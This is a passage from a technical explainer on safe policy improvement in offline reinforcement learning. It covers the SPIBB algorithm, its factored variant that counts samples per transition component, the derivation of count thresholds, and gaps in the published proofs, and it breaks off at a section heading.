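# Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping in factored and structured environments

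## What is safe policy improvement, and why does it need so much data?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that computes a rule for making decisions from recorded data alone. An existing rule already controls a gas turbine, picks treatments in a hospital or recommends items in a web shop, for example, and a log contains its past decisions and their results. The task is to compute a better rule from that log, with a guarantee that the new rule will very probably not do much worse than the old one.

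The guarantee matters because a product manager will usually refuse to deploy an untested policy without some assurance about how it compares with the current one, as *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) observes. Mistakes can also take a long time to surface. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions crop management and clinical tests, where several years may pass before anyone can judge an outcome. That paper introduced SPIBB, the algorithm that the work on structured environments builds on.

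### The model and the log

The standard model of such a system is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the system is in a state s from a finite set S, and the decision-maker picks an action a from a finite set A. The decision-maker collects a reward R(s, a), and the system moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Given s and a, the next state does not depend on earlier history. The sizes of the two sets are written |S| and |A|.

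A policy π gives, for each state, a probability π(a | s) of taking each action. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36 percent of its undiscounted value. The performance of a policy π is V(π, M), its expected return from the starting state of the MDP M. Vmax is a known bound on the absolute value of the return.

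In the offline setting, the transition probabilities are unknown, and the only data is a fixed set of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) collected by the policy already in use, called the baseline policy π_b. The count N(s, a) is the number of times the baseline took action a in state s. The estimate of each transition probability is its observed frequency, so if N(s, a) = 40 and 30 of those transitions led to s′, the estimated probability of reaching s′ is 0.75. The estimates for every state-action pair together form an estimated model, M̂.

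### The criterion

An algorithm achieves safe policy improvement (SPI) if the policy π that it returns satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π, M) ≥ V(π_b, M) − ζ

where M is the true environment. The user picks both parameters. δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails, typically because the log happened to be unrepresentative, and ζ is the admissible loss, measured in units of return.

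An algorithm that always returns the baseline meets this criterion perfectly, as Simão (2023) notes in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, so meeting it doesn't show that an algorithm is useful. Algorithms are therefore compared by how much they improve on the baseline, and from how little data, while still meeting the criterion. "Safe" here means only safe relative to the baseline. If the baseline sometimes crashes the vehicle, the new policy may do so too. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) treats avoiding unsafe states as a separate guarantee and adds a mechanism for it, a "shield" that restricts which actions the policy may take.

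### Why the best policy in the estimated model can be a bad one

Deploying the policy that is optimal in the estimated model can go wrong, as a single decision between two actions shows. The steady action always gives a reward of 0.5. The gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.1. The baseline chooses the steady action 99% of the time and the gamble 1% of the time, for an expected return of 0.496.

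Suppose the log covers 100 visits and contains one gamble, the expected number. That gamble succeeds with probability 0.1. If it did, the estimated model values gambling at 1, and the optimal policy in that model is to gamble always. The true value of that policy is 0.1, four fifths less than the baseline's. A realistic problem has many such decisions. With fifty of them, about five will go wrong on average, and the chance that none does is roughly half a percent. Maximization makes this worse than ordinary estimation error because it selects the state-action pairs whose estimated values are inflated by noise.

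Laroche and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated grid of 25 cells, where an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one and each move goes in the intended direction only 75 percent of the time. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times and measured average performance across all runs and across the worst 1 percent. Optimizing the estimated model beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data included only one or two samples of them. When they collected the data with a uniformly random policy instead, the same method became safe at 100 trajectories. This suggests that uneven coverage caused the failures more than the amount of data did.

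Theoretical results support this. The usual measure of error for a state-action pair is the L1 error, the sum over all next states of the absolute difference between estimated and true probability, which is at most 2. Petrik and colleagues bound the loss of the naive policy against the true optimum by a constant times the largest L1 error over all pairs, so one badly estimated pair is enough to make the bound useless. In the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the largest error bound would always have been 2, so the theorem would have given no useful guarantee.

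### Keeping the baseline where the data are thin

One remedy is to consider every model that is plausible given the data and choose the policy whose worst-case advantage over the baseline is largest. Petrik and colleagues proposed this and proved that it is NP-hard, which in practice rules out exact solutions for large problems. Comparing the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case is easier to compute, but it rejects good policies. In one of their examples, the optimal policy beats the baseline by 1 in every plausible model, but the test rejects it because its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is +10.

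Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) imposes an easily enforced restriction on the policy rather than trying to find the best safe one. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not statistical resampling.

1. Count N(s, a) for every state-action pair and build the estimated model.
2. Put every pair whose count falls below a count threshold into the bootstrapped set. The remaining pairs are known pairs.
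3. For every bootstrapped pair, copy the baseline's probability: π(a | s) = π_b(a | s).
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the known action with the highest estimated value. Then recompute the values in the estimated model under this new policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

In the gambling example, any threshold above one sample keeps the probability of gambling at the baseline's 1 percent. The new policy is therefore the same as the baseline and performs no worse.

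Πb denotes the set of policies that agree with the baseline on all bootstrapped pairs, and the algorithm above is accordingly called Πb-SPIBB. Laroche and colleagues also tried a relaxed version, Π≤b-SPIBB, which may lower the probability of a bootstrapped action but may not raise it. They illustrate the difference with one state and four actions, two of which have too few samples:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough samples? | Πb-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB |
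|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action a₄ has the highest estimate, but that estimate rests on too little data, so both versions leave its probability at 0.2. Both assign the known actions' combined probability of 0.7 to a₃, leaving none for a₂. The relaxed version also moves a₁'s 0.1 to a₃ because a₁ looks poor.

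Πb-SPIBB comes with a proof, and the idea behind it is fairly simple. The baseline is itself a member of Πb, so the best policy in Πb does at least as well as the baseline in the estimated model. What remains is to show that the estimated model values both policies accurately. Policies in Πb depart from the baseline only at known pairs, where the L1 error is at most some small ε. For the bootstrapped pairs, the proof merges the stretches in which the policy copies the baseline into single multi-step moves. This step requires that the baseline produced the log, so that the recorded stretches match the ones the new policy will follow. The value of any policy in Πb is then off by at most 2εVmax/(1 − γ). Applying this once to the new policy and once to the baseline gives the guaranteed loss:

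ζ = 4εVmax/(1 − γ) − [V(π, M̂) − V(π_b, M̂)]

The bracket is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It is never negative, so it can only shrink the guaranteed loss.

The original work has no such proof for Π≤b-SPIBB, and a change to the gambling example suggests why. If the gamble pays 100 on success instead of 1, it is worth 10 on average, and the baseline's expected return is 0.595. The single recorded gamble still fails nine times in ten. When it does, Π≤b-SPIBB stops gambling and its expected return falls to 0.5, below the baseline. But in the experiments with data collected by the baseline, Π≤b-SPIBB was safer than Πb-SPIBB and usually performed better. Laroche and colleagues link this to a sensible baseline favouring good actions, so that the actions it rarely takes tend to be worse. With data from the random policy, Πb-SPIBB did slightly better.

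### Where the count threshold comes from

How many samples make a pair known? In the form that Simão's thesis gives, the original threshold is

m = (2/ε²) · log(|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ)

with the natural logarithm. Petrik and colleagues had already derived the underlying bound. They start from a standard inequality: after N samples of one pair, the probability that the L1 error reaches ε is at most 2^|S| · exp(−Nε²/2). There are |S||A| pairs, and the estimates for all of them should hold at once, so each pair gets an equal share δ/(|S||A|) of the permitted failure probability. Setting the bound equal to that share and solving for N yields m.

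Because of the factor 2/ε², halving the error takes four times the samples. The step from ε to ζ multiplies the error by 4Vmax/(1 − γ), which is often in the hundreds or thousands, so ε has to be tiny. Increasing confidence takes relatively few extra samples because δ is inside the logarithm. Going from a 5 percent to a 0.1 percent chance of failure adds only about 3.9 to the logarithm. The factor |S||A|, which accounts for the number of distributions to estimate, has a similarly small effect.

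The bound requires so much data because of the term 2^|S|, the number of subsets of next states. The L1 error is twice the largest difference between the estimated and true probabilities of any subset, so the bound must cover every subset. The logarithm turns 2^|S| into |S| · log 2, so the threshold grows in proportion to the number of states. This assumes the worst case, in which any state can follow any other. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) later reduced the growth to logarithmic for flat methods.

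Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, calculated the threshold for a toy problem called Wet Chicken. A boat on a five-by-five river grid earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, and starts over if it falls. The problem has 25 states and 5 actions. For δ = 0.05 and a tolerated loss of 8, they report a threshold of 1,832,114 samples per state-action pair. The formula of Laroche and colleagues, which has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, gives about 2.07 million for the same inputs. Under either formula, reaching the threshold for all 125 pairs would take more than 200 million transitions.

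The guarantee is also weak. The baseline in this test scores 29.5, and the guarantee allows a drop to 21.5, close to the 20.7 scored by choosing actions uniformly at random. Scholl and colleagues left Πb-SPIBB out of their comparison of guarantees because, at such a threshold, it would return the baseline on any dataset of reasonable size.

In their performance tests on the same river, they had set the threshold to 7. Choosing thresholds by hand is common practice, and Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, take it as evidence that existing methods scale poorly. With 7 samples, the formula bounds the L1 error by about 2.7, but the L1 error can never exceed 2, so the bound gives no formal guarantee at this threshold. Low thresholds do still seem to offer protection in practice. Laroche and colleagues tested a threshold of 10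 on randomly generated MDPs with 50 states and a baseline that was already close to optimal, and the SPIBB variants were the only methods they judged safe in the worst 1 percent of runs.

### Two limits of counting joint states

The procedure so far is a flat method, which treats every state separately and shares no samples between them. This could conceivably work for a river with 25 positions. But in most systems the state consists of several variables, and the number of joint states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. A machine with 10 on-off components has 1,024 joint states, and one with 20 components has 1,048,576.

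The flat threshold follows this growth. With four actions, δ = 0.05 and a fairly lax ε of 0.1, it is about 144,000 samples per state-action pair for 10 components and about 145 million for 20. The larger system also has more than four million pairs, so the same log provides far fewer samples per pair on average. Much of this data is unnecessary if each component's next condition depends on only two or three others, because one could then count samples per variable instead of per joint state.

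The other limit, which more data would not remove, is that SPIBB cannot choose an action in a state where the baseline never takes it. The count for that state-action pair stays at zero, so the pair remains in the bootstrapped set and SPIBB copies the baseline's probability, which is also zero. The relaxed version has the same limit, since it may only lower the probabilities of bootstrapped pairs. The extreme case is a deterministic baseline, which always takes the same action in a given state, as many hand-written controllers do. Each state then has data on only one action, and a flat SPIBB method can only return the baseline. Scholl and colleagues had this problem with their river baseline, which was deterministic at first. They got around it by mixing in random actions 10 percent of the time, which is easy in a simulator but impossible if the log already exists.

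Yet the log may well contain the missing information. As Simão points out, the baseline may have taken the same action in other states that have the same values for every variable relevant to the action's effects. A flat method uses those samples only to estimate the action's effects in the states where they were collected.

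## How can samples be counted per factor instead of per state?

An algorithm can reuse a sample from one state in another only if it has information about which differences between the two states affect the outcome. A factored Markov decision process (factored MDP) contains this information. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) uses it in a version of SPIBB called Factored Πb-SPIBB, which counts samples per factor instead of per state and keeps most of the rest of SPIBB unchanged.

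### Variables, parents and components

A state in a factored MDP is a list of values, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each variable X₁, …, Xₙ. Under a given action, the next value of a variable depends on the current values of only some of the variables, called its parents. A variable is usually one of its own parents. For example, a room that is warm now will probably still be warm in a minute.

A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) is a graph that records the parents of each variable. It has one column of nodes for the variables at the current step and another for the same variables at the next step, with an arrow from each parent to the variable it influences. Each action has its own graph because actions differ in their effects.

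Every variable in the second column comes with a table of probabilities, which has one row for each setting of its parents. Simão gives an example with three on-off variables, in which the parents of X₂ are X₁ and X₂ itself:

| X₁ now | X₂ now | Probability that X₂ is on next |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.5 |
| on | off | 0.3 |
| off | on | 0.1 |
| off | off | 0.2 |

X₃ does not appear in the table, so each row holds for two joint states, one with X₃ on and one with X₃ off. A row of this kind is a transition component: the distribution of one variable's next value for one action and one setting of its parents. The probability of a complete next state is the product of one entry per variable,

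P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′₁ | u₁, a) · P(s′₂ | u₂, a) · … · P(s′ₙ | uₙ, a)

where uᵢ is the setting of Xᵢ's parents in state s.

One of the two assumptions behind this representation is that each variable has few parents. The formula holds for any number of parents, but a variable with k binary parents has a table of 2ᵏ rows, so the saving shrinks quickly as k grows.

The other assumption is that, given the current state and action, the next values of the variables are independent. Two machines that share a power supply violate it. If the supply fails 10 percent of the time and nothing else goes wrong, each machine's table correctly gives a failure probability of 0.1. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.01 chance that both fail together, but the true chance is 0.1. More data will not fix this error, because both tables are already correct.

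DBNs can express such correlations with extra arrows between variables in the second column, as in *Correlated Action Effects in Decision Theoretic Regression* (2013). Koller and Parr (2013), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, leave those arrows out to keep their algorithm simple. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes their absence as a common assumption, which Simão and Spaan also make. A modeller who knows about the shared power supply can merge the two machines into one variable with four values, which restores the product form but makes the tables larger.

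When both assumptions hold, the model can be much smaller than the state space. The machine with four actions and 10 on-off components, each depending on itself and two neighbours, has 2³ = 8 parent settings per component. This makes 10 × 8 × 4 = 320 transition components, each with a single unknown probability. A flat method has to estimate 4,096 distributions, each over 1,024 next states. With 20 components, the factored count doubles to 640, while the flat count rises to about 4.2 million. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) describes the reduction in model size as often exponential.

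Learning can also benefit from factored structure. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the number of DBN parameters, given the graph and a method for approximate planning. However, the algorithm could explore, which a safe policy improvement algorithm with a fixed log cannot do.

### Strehl's dependency function

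Simão and Spaan do not describe the structure with a graph. They use a more flexible device from Strehl (2007), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored-State MDPs*. The dependency function D takes a state, an action and a variable, and returns an identifier j = D(s, a, Xᵢ). Two situations with the same identifier share one distribution for the next value. The transition probability becomes

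P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(s′ᵢ | D(s, a, Xᵢ))

An ordinary DBN is the special case in which the identifier consists of the variable, the action and the values of the variable's parents. But the dependency function can also merge rows of a conditional probability table, which the graph alone cannot represent.

Suppose a door separates two rooms, and each room's temperature has ten levels. The next temperature in room 1 depends on both rooms' temperatures when the door is open, but only on room 1's when it is closed. In a DBN, both temperatures and the door must be parents, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rows per action. The dependency function can omit room 2 when the door is closed, which leaves 100 components for the open door and 10 for the closed one. A dependence that holds only in some circumstances is usually called context-specific (in)dependence. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored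 Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000) captures it by replacing the tables with decision trees, which test a variable only on the branches where it matters.

The dependency function can also merge actions. Koller and Parr note that many actions directly change only a few variables, while the rest follow a default pattern. This matters a lot in SysAdmin, a standard test problem in which an administrator looks after a network of machines. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, use SysAdmin to illustrate dependency identifiers. A machine's identifier includes its own condition and that of its connected neighbours, because a machine fails more often when its neighbours are down.

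Simão and Spaan use a SysAdmin network of eight machines in a ring, with 256 joint states and nine actions. Let the actions be to restart one of the machines or to do nothing, and assume that a restart is equally likely to succeed whatever the current condition of the machine and its neighbours. The number of distributions to learn then depends heavily on how the modeller describes the structure:

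| Description | Distributions to learn |
|---|---|
| Flat: one per joint state and action | 256 × 9 = 2,304 |
| DBN: one per machine, action and parent setting (a restarted machine has no parents) | 8 × (8 × 8 + 1) = 520 |
| Dependency function that merges all actions leaving a machine alone | 8 × (8 + 1) = 72 |
| The same, with all eight machines identical | 9 |

Each row of the table assumes more about the environment than the row above it. Simão's thesis uses the second description and keeps separate counts for each action, which is simpler to specify but pools fewer samples.

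### Two counters and a product

The counting scheme comes from factored R-max, an online learning algorithm. R-max treats every state-action pair with too few samples as if it gave the highest possible reward, which leads the learner to try it. Factored R-max does the same for transition components. SPIBB instead follows the baseline where data are scarce, but it needs the same information about where that is.

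For each identifier j there is a component counter n(j), the number of times the log contains a transition in which some variable had identifier j. A second set of counters, n(x, j), records how often the variable then took the value x. The estimate of a transition component is the ratio

P̂(x | j) = n(x, j) / n(j)

and the estimate of the complete transition probability is the product of these ratios over all variables.

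In the published definitions, the component counter sums over all variables, while the outcome counter refers to a single variable. This makes no difference as long as no two variables share an identifier. But if two identical machines share one, the denominator counts samples from both machines and the numerator counts samples from only one, so the estimated probabilities no longer sum to 1. To avoid this, the outcome counter has to sum over the same variables as the component counter.

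In a house with three rooms in a row, suppose the log contains a step from temperatures (4, 6, 2) to (5, 6, 2) while the heater in room 1 was on. A flat method adds one to a single pair count. The factored method adds one to three component counters:

- room 1 at level 4 with its neighbour at 6
- room 2 at level 6 with its neighbours at 4 and 2
- room 3 at level 2 with its neighbour at 6

If the estimates for the three observed outcomes are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the estimated probability of this joint transition is their product, 0.504. The method can also give a sensible probability to a joint next state that never occurred in the log, as long as each variable's value in that state did.

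A state-action pair is a known pair only if every one of its components has enough samples:

n(D(s, a, Xᵢ)) ≥ mᵢ for every variable Xᵢ

Here mᵢ is the count threshold for variable Xᵢ. The test has to cover all variables because errors in the components add up in the product, so one badly estimated component can make the joint distribution inaccurate. Every visit to a state-action pair is also a visit to each of its components, so a component count is never smaller than the flat count N(s, a). With equal thresholds, any pair classified as known under a flat method is therefore also classified as known under the factored method.

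### The algorithm, line by line

Factored Πb-SPIBB takes the same inputs as the flat algorithm (the log, the baseline policy, the error ε and the failure probability δ), plus the dependency function. The user must therefore know the structure in advance, though not the probabilities.

1. Estimate every transition component from the two counters. The flat algorithm would estimate a distribution over joint next states for every pair at this point.
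2. Compute the set of bootstrapped pairs. This is the set of all pairs that fail the test above for at least one variable.
3. Restrict the policies to Πb, exactly as in the flat algorithm.
4. Return the policy in Πb with the highest value in the estimated model M̂, whose transition probabilities are now products of component estimates.

Using the relaxed restriction in line 3 instead gives Factored Π≤b-SPIBB.

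The algorithm uses the factored structure in lines 1 and 2, and in line 4 through the estimated model, but the policy itself stays flat. Line 2 goes through all joint states to decide which pairs are known, and in their experiments Simão and Spaan compute the new policy with ordinary value iteration, which stores and updates one value per joint state. Five rooms with ten temperature levels each have 100,000 joint states, and a full transition table for one action could have up to ten billion entries. Simão and Spaan say their main goal is a more precise estimate of the transition function. The algorithm needs less data, but it does not by itself reduce the computation needed for planning.

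They also assume, for simplicity, that the reward function is known. This is reasonable when a system's designers wrote the reward function themselves, but the factored method relies on this assumption more than a flat one does. A flat SPIBB method only switches to actions that the log contains, along with their rewards. The factored method can switch to an action that the baseline never took in that state, and the log has no reward for it. Without a known reward function, the method would also have to estimate rewards from shared samples. Simão and Spaan suggest that this is possible when the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on a few variables.

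One member of the SPIBB family, a value-based variant also proposed by Laroche and colleagues, did not get a factored version. This variant plans with an estimate of how well the baseline performs after each bootstrapped pair, and returns control to the baseline when execution reaches such a pair. Pooling samples for that estimate would require values that depend on only a few variables, which is rare even when the transitions are well factored.

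To see why, suppose that only the temperature of room 1 affects the reward in the row of rooms. One step ahead, that temperature depends on rooms 1 and 2. Room 2 depends in turn on room 3, so the reward depends on three rooms two steps ahead and on all five after four steps. Koller and Parr note that, in general, the value function eventually depends on every variable that influences a reward, directly or indirectly. Πb-SPIBB avoids this difficulty because it needs pooled samples only for single-step transitions.

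### Why three rooms pool less than five

Simão and Spaan illustrate the benefit of factoring with the example of controlling the temperatures T₁, T₂ and T₃ of three rooms. Room 1 shares a wall only with room 2, so its next temperature does not depend on T₃ once T₁ and T₂ are given. All samples with the same T₁ and T₂ can therefore go into one estimate. They conclude that a safe algorithm would need fewer samples to change how it controls room 1.

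Counting per factor pools samples across joint states only when a component's parents leave out some of the state variables. Suppose three rooms in a row each have a temperature with ten levels, for 1,000 joint states, and each room's next temperature depends on its own temperature and those of the rooms it shares a wall with. The components for rooms 1 and 3 each have two parent temperatures and therefore 100 parent settings, each of which pools the samples of ten joint states. Room 2 shares a wall with both other rooms, so its component has all three temperatures as parents and 1,000 parent settings, one for each joint state. With separate counts for each action, its component count is exactly the flat count N(s, a).

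A pair must pass the test for every variable, so the test for room 2 limits every pair, even though the estimate for room 1 rests on roughly ten times as many samples. Only a lower threshold, not pooling, can reduce the number of samples needed for a known pair. The theory permits a lower threshold because each distribution now covers ten temperatures instead of 1,000 joint states. The factored method also has more distributions to estimate: 100 + 1,000 + 100 = 1,200 per action, against 1,000 for a flat method.

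A longer row of rooms changes this completely, because an inner room still has only three parents however many rooms there are:

| Rooms in a row | Joint states | Joint states pooled per end-room component | Joint states pooled per inner-room component | Components per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 3,200 |
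| 10 | 10 billion | 100 million | 10 million | 8,200 |

With five rooms, an inner room's component pools samples from 100 joint states. Suppose there are six actions (turn on one of the five heaters, or none) and a log of one million transitions that covers all states and actions evenly. A flat method then has fewer than two samples per state-action pair, while the factored method has about 167 for each inner-room component and about 1,667 for each end-room component. With a threshold of 100 samples, every pair would count as known under the factored method, but none would under the flat method.

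The end rooms' 1,667 samples improve their estimates but do not make any pair known sooner. How soon a pair becomes known depends on the variable with the most parent settings, which may not be the one with the most parents, because a parent with ten levels creates more settings than a parent with two. A real log also covers some settings far better than others, so a variable with few parents can be the bottleneck in states the baseline rarely visits.

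The average number of parents is therefore a poor guide to how much data factoring will save. In the SysAdmin ring, each machine has eight parent settings, and each setting pools 256/8 = 32 joint states. If the eight machines are instead arranged as a star, with one central machine connected to the other seven, each outer machine has only four parent settings. But the central machine depends on all eight machines, so it has 256 parent settings, and every state-action pair goes back to its flat count.

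Sometimes more knowledge of the environment can relieve such a bottleneck. If room 2 in the three-room house responds only to its own temperature and the sum of its neighbours' temperatures, the dependency function can use that sum instead of the two values. The sum of two ten-level temperatures takes 19 values, so room 2 has 190 components per action instead of 1,000, and each pools samples from about five joint states on average. The pooling is uneven, because ten combinations of T₁ and T₃ give the middle sum and only one gives the lowest. A DBN cannot express this without an additional variable, since both neighbours remain parents of room 2.

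### Learning about actions the baseline never tried

Component counts also make it possible to change a deterministic baseline, which a flat SPIBB method returns unchanged, because a state-action pair (s, a) can become known even if N(s, a) = 0. Each variable's component needs samples from states where that variable's parents had the same values as in s, and these states can differ between variables.

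The conference paper by Simão and Spaan states this condition too loosely, requiring only that the variable itself have the same value in the other state. The estimate requires all of the variable's parents to have the same values in both states, and Simão's thesis corrects the condition accordingly.

Suppose the baseline in the five-room house always heats the coldest room, or the lowest-numbered of them if there is a tie. In the state (2, 5, 4, 6, 7), it heats room 1 every time. Could we tell from the log what would happen if it heated room 3 instead?

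If the counts are separate for each action, then for each room the log must contain a state in which that room's parents had the right values and the baseline heated room 3.

| Variable | Parent values needed | A state where the baseline heats room 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 2, 5 | (2, 5, 1, 6, 7) |
| Room 2 | 2, 5, 4 | none |
| Room 3 | 5, 4, 6 | (7, 5, 4, 6, 8) |
| Room 4 | 4, 6, 7 | (8, 9, 4, 6, 7) |
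| Room 5 | 6, 7 | (8, 9, 4, 6, 7) |

Four of the five components can have samples, but the component for room 2 cannot. Its parents include room 1 at level 2 and room 3 at level 4, and the baseline never heats room 3 while room 1 is colder. The state-action pair therefore stays in the bootstrapped set, however long the log is.

A dependency function that merges actions removes this obstacle. Each room's identifier records the temperatures of the room and its neighbours and, of the action, only whether the room's own heater is on. For room 2, heating room 3 is then the same as heating room 1, since its own heater is off either way. The state (2, 5, 4, 6, 7) therefore supplies the samples for rooms 2, 4 and 5. Samples for room 1 with its heater off come from states such as (2, 5, 1, 6, 7), and those for room 3 with its heater on come from states such as (7, 5, 4, 6, 8). With enough visits to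 each, the pair becomes known, and the algorithm can choose to heat room 3 in a state where the baseline never has.

Πb-SPIBB also places a condition on the baseline's own action. A deterministic baseline gives that action a probability of 1. If this state-action pair is in the bootstrapped set, the new policy must copy that probability, which leaves none for other actions. So both the old action and the new one must be known before the policy can change. The relaxed version, Π≤b-SPIBB, needs only the new action to be known, since it may lower the probability of a bootstrapped action. But it would then be abandoning an action whose effects it has not estimated well, and the original work had no proof for this kind of change.

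Simão and Spaan tested the idea on their SysAdmin ring. Their baseline always takes the action with the second-highest expected value, so it can be improved in every state. Only the factored methods improved on this baseline.

Whether this works on another log depends on how the baseline picks actions. It works in the five-room house because the baseline's actions depend on all five temperatures, so the decision to heat room 3 varies even when the temperatures of room 3 and its neighbours stay the same. If each room instead had its own thermostat, which switched the heater on below level 4 and off otherwise, no log would contain a room at level 6 with its heater on. Pooling samples across states could not supply the missing component, because every state with a room at level 6 would lack it too.

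## What does the factored guarantee promise, and how many samples does it ask for?

Factored Πb-SPIBB comes with the same promise as the flat algorithm. Simão and Spaan set the count threshold for each variable Xᵢ to

mᵢ = (2|X|²/ε²) · log(|Q| · 2^|Dom(Xᵢ)| / δ)

where |X| is the number of variables, |Dom(Xᵢ)| is the number of values Xᵢ can take, and |Q| is the number of transition components. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then loses at most ζ against the baseline, where ζ is, as before, 4εVmax/(1 − γ) minus the improvement that the estimated model predicts. If that improvement is the larger of the two, ζ is negative and the theorem promises a real gain.

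Most of the proof concerns the accuracy of a product of component estimates, and that part is essentially complete. The rest comes from the flat proof and doesn't carry over as easily as the paper suggests.

### From one component to the whole state

The proof starts with a single transition component, for example the next condition of one machine, given its own condition and that of its two neighbours. Weissman and colleagues showed in 2003 that after n samples of a distribution over k outcomes, the probability that the L1 error reaches e is at most

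(2ᵏ − 2) · exp(−ne²/2)

The flat proof uses the same inequality with k = |S|. In the factored proof, k is only the number of values one variable can take, which is 2 for an on-off machine.

The algorithm needs an accurate distribution over joint next states, though, and it obtains one by multiplying component estimates. Strehl's lemma states that if each of the |X| components has an L1 error of at most ε/|X|, the product has an L1 error of at most ε. To see why, take two variables with true distributions P and Q and estimates P̂ and Q̂. Let ΔP(x) and ΔQ(y) be the errors in the single probabilities, estimate minus truth. The error in a joint probability then splits into two terms:

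P̂(x)Q̂(y) − P(x)Q(y) = ΔP(x)·Q̂(y) + P(x)·ΔQ(y)

We take absolute values and sum over all x and y. In the first term, the values Q̂(y) sum to 1, which leaves the L1 error of P̂. In the second term, the values P(x) sum to 1, which leaves the L1 error of Q̂. The joint error is therefore at most the sum of these two errors. Adding the remaining variables one at a time extends this bound to any number of variables.

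For example, suppose two machines keep running with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, and the estimates are 0.75 and 0.85. Each component has an L1 error of 0.1. The true joint probabilities are 0.72, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.02, and the estimated ones are 0.6375, 0.1125, 0.2125 and 0.0375. The joint L1 error is 0.165, which is below the bound of 0.2.

The bound can become much looser with more variables. If eight machines each have an even chance of running and each estimate has the same small error e, the joint error is only about 2.2e, while the lemma allows for 8e. The joint error comes close to the sum of the individual errors only when the components are almost deterministic. Those components also need the fewest samples to estimate accurately, but Weissman's inequality doesn't take this into account.

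### Where the factored threshold comes from

As in the flat derivation, the estimates share the permitted failure probability equally, so each of the |Q| components gets δ/|Q|. The chance that any of them fails is then at most δ (a union bound). Setting e = ε/|X| in Weissman's inequality and dropping the −2 for simplicity gives the condition

2^|Dom(Xᵢ)| · exp(−nε²/(2|X|²)) = δ/|Q|

Solving for n yields mᵢ.

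The factored threshold replaces the flat threshold's exponent |S| with the smaller |Dom(Xᵢ)|, and |S||A| with |Q|. It also adds a factor of |X|², because each component is allowed only 1/|X| of the total error and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. This factor multiplies the rest of the formula, so a component often needs more samples than a joint state-action pair does under the flat formula.

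Weissman's inequality assumes that the number of samples was fixed in advance, but the number in a log depends on how the recorded episodes went. Simão and Spaan's proof does not address this. A simple fix is to estimate each component from only its first mᵢ samples.

### The step that the factored proof borrows

So far the proof shows that, with high probability, every known pair has an accurate distribution over next states. The theorem is about the returns of whole policies, and these policies also visit bootstrapped pairs. To get from accurate distributions to returns, Simão and Spaan write only that the proof is similar to the flat one, and Simão does the same in the later thesis version.

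In the flat proof, Laroche and colleagues rewrite the environment so that only known pairs count as decisions. Each known pair (s, a) becomes an "option", in which the system takes action a in state s and then follows the baseline through bootstrapped actions until it next takes a known action. Options can last different numbers of steps, which makes the rewritten environment a semi-MDP. In any state, the chance that the option ends is the total probability the baseline gives to the known actions there. All policies in Πb behave identically inside an option, so they differ only in which options they choose.

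The appendix then proves in full that if, for each option, the estimated discounted distribution over end states is accurate to within ε and the estimated reward to within a corresponding margin, the estimated value of any policy in Πb is off by at most 2εVmax/(1 − γ). Laroche and colleagues suspect that the factor of 2 is unnecessary but do not prove it. Removing it would cut the required number of samples to a quarter, since the threshold grows with 1/ε².

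The appendix states as a proposition, without writing out the proof, that the options are estimated this accurately under a condition on the count N(s, a). It describes the proof as similar to one by Petrik and colleagues, whose bound covers single-step transitions.

For a flat method the claim is plausible. If the log contains (s, a) a thousand times, each occurrence is followed by a stretch of the baseline's own behaviour, so the log also contains about a thousand samples of the option. However, the estimated model chains together single-step estimates, some based on very few samples, instead of using the observed frequencies of the options' end states. A pair that the baseline rarely takes is poorly estimated but also has little weight in the chain. The errors should therefore stay small, though the appendix doesn't show this.

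In the factored case, two parts of the argument break down:

- Strehl's lemma applies to distributions that are products over the variables. The state at the end of a multi-step option generally has no such form, because the variables influence one another along the way. The proposition by Simão and Spaan mentions options, but its proof bounds only single steps.
- A pair can be known although N(s, a) = 0. Its samples then come from other states, and the stretches that follow them in the log start from those other states too. The log need not contain a single sample of the option itself.

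### A known action that leads into unknown territory

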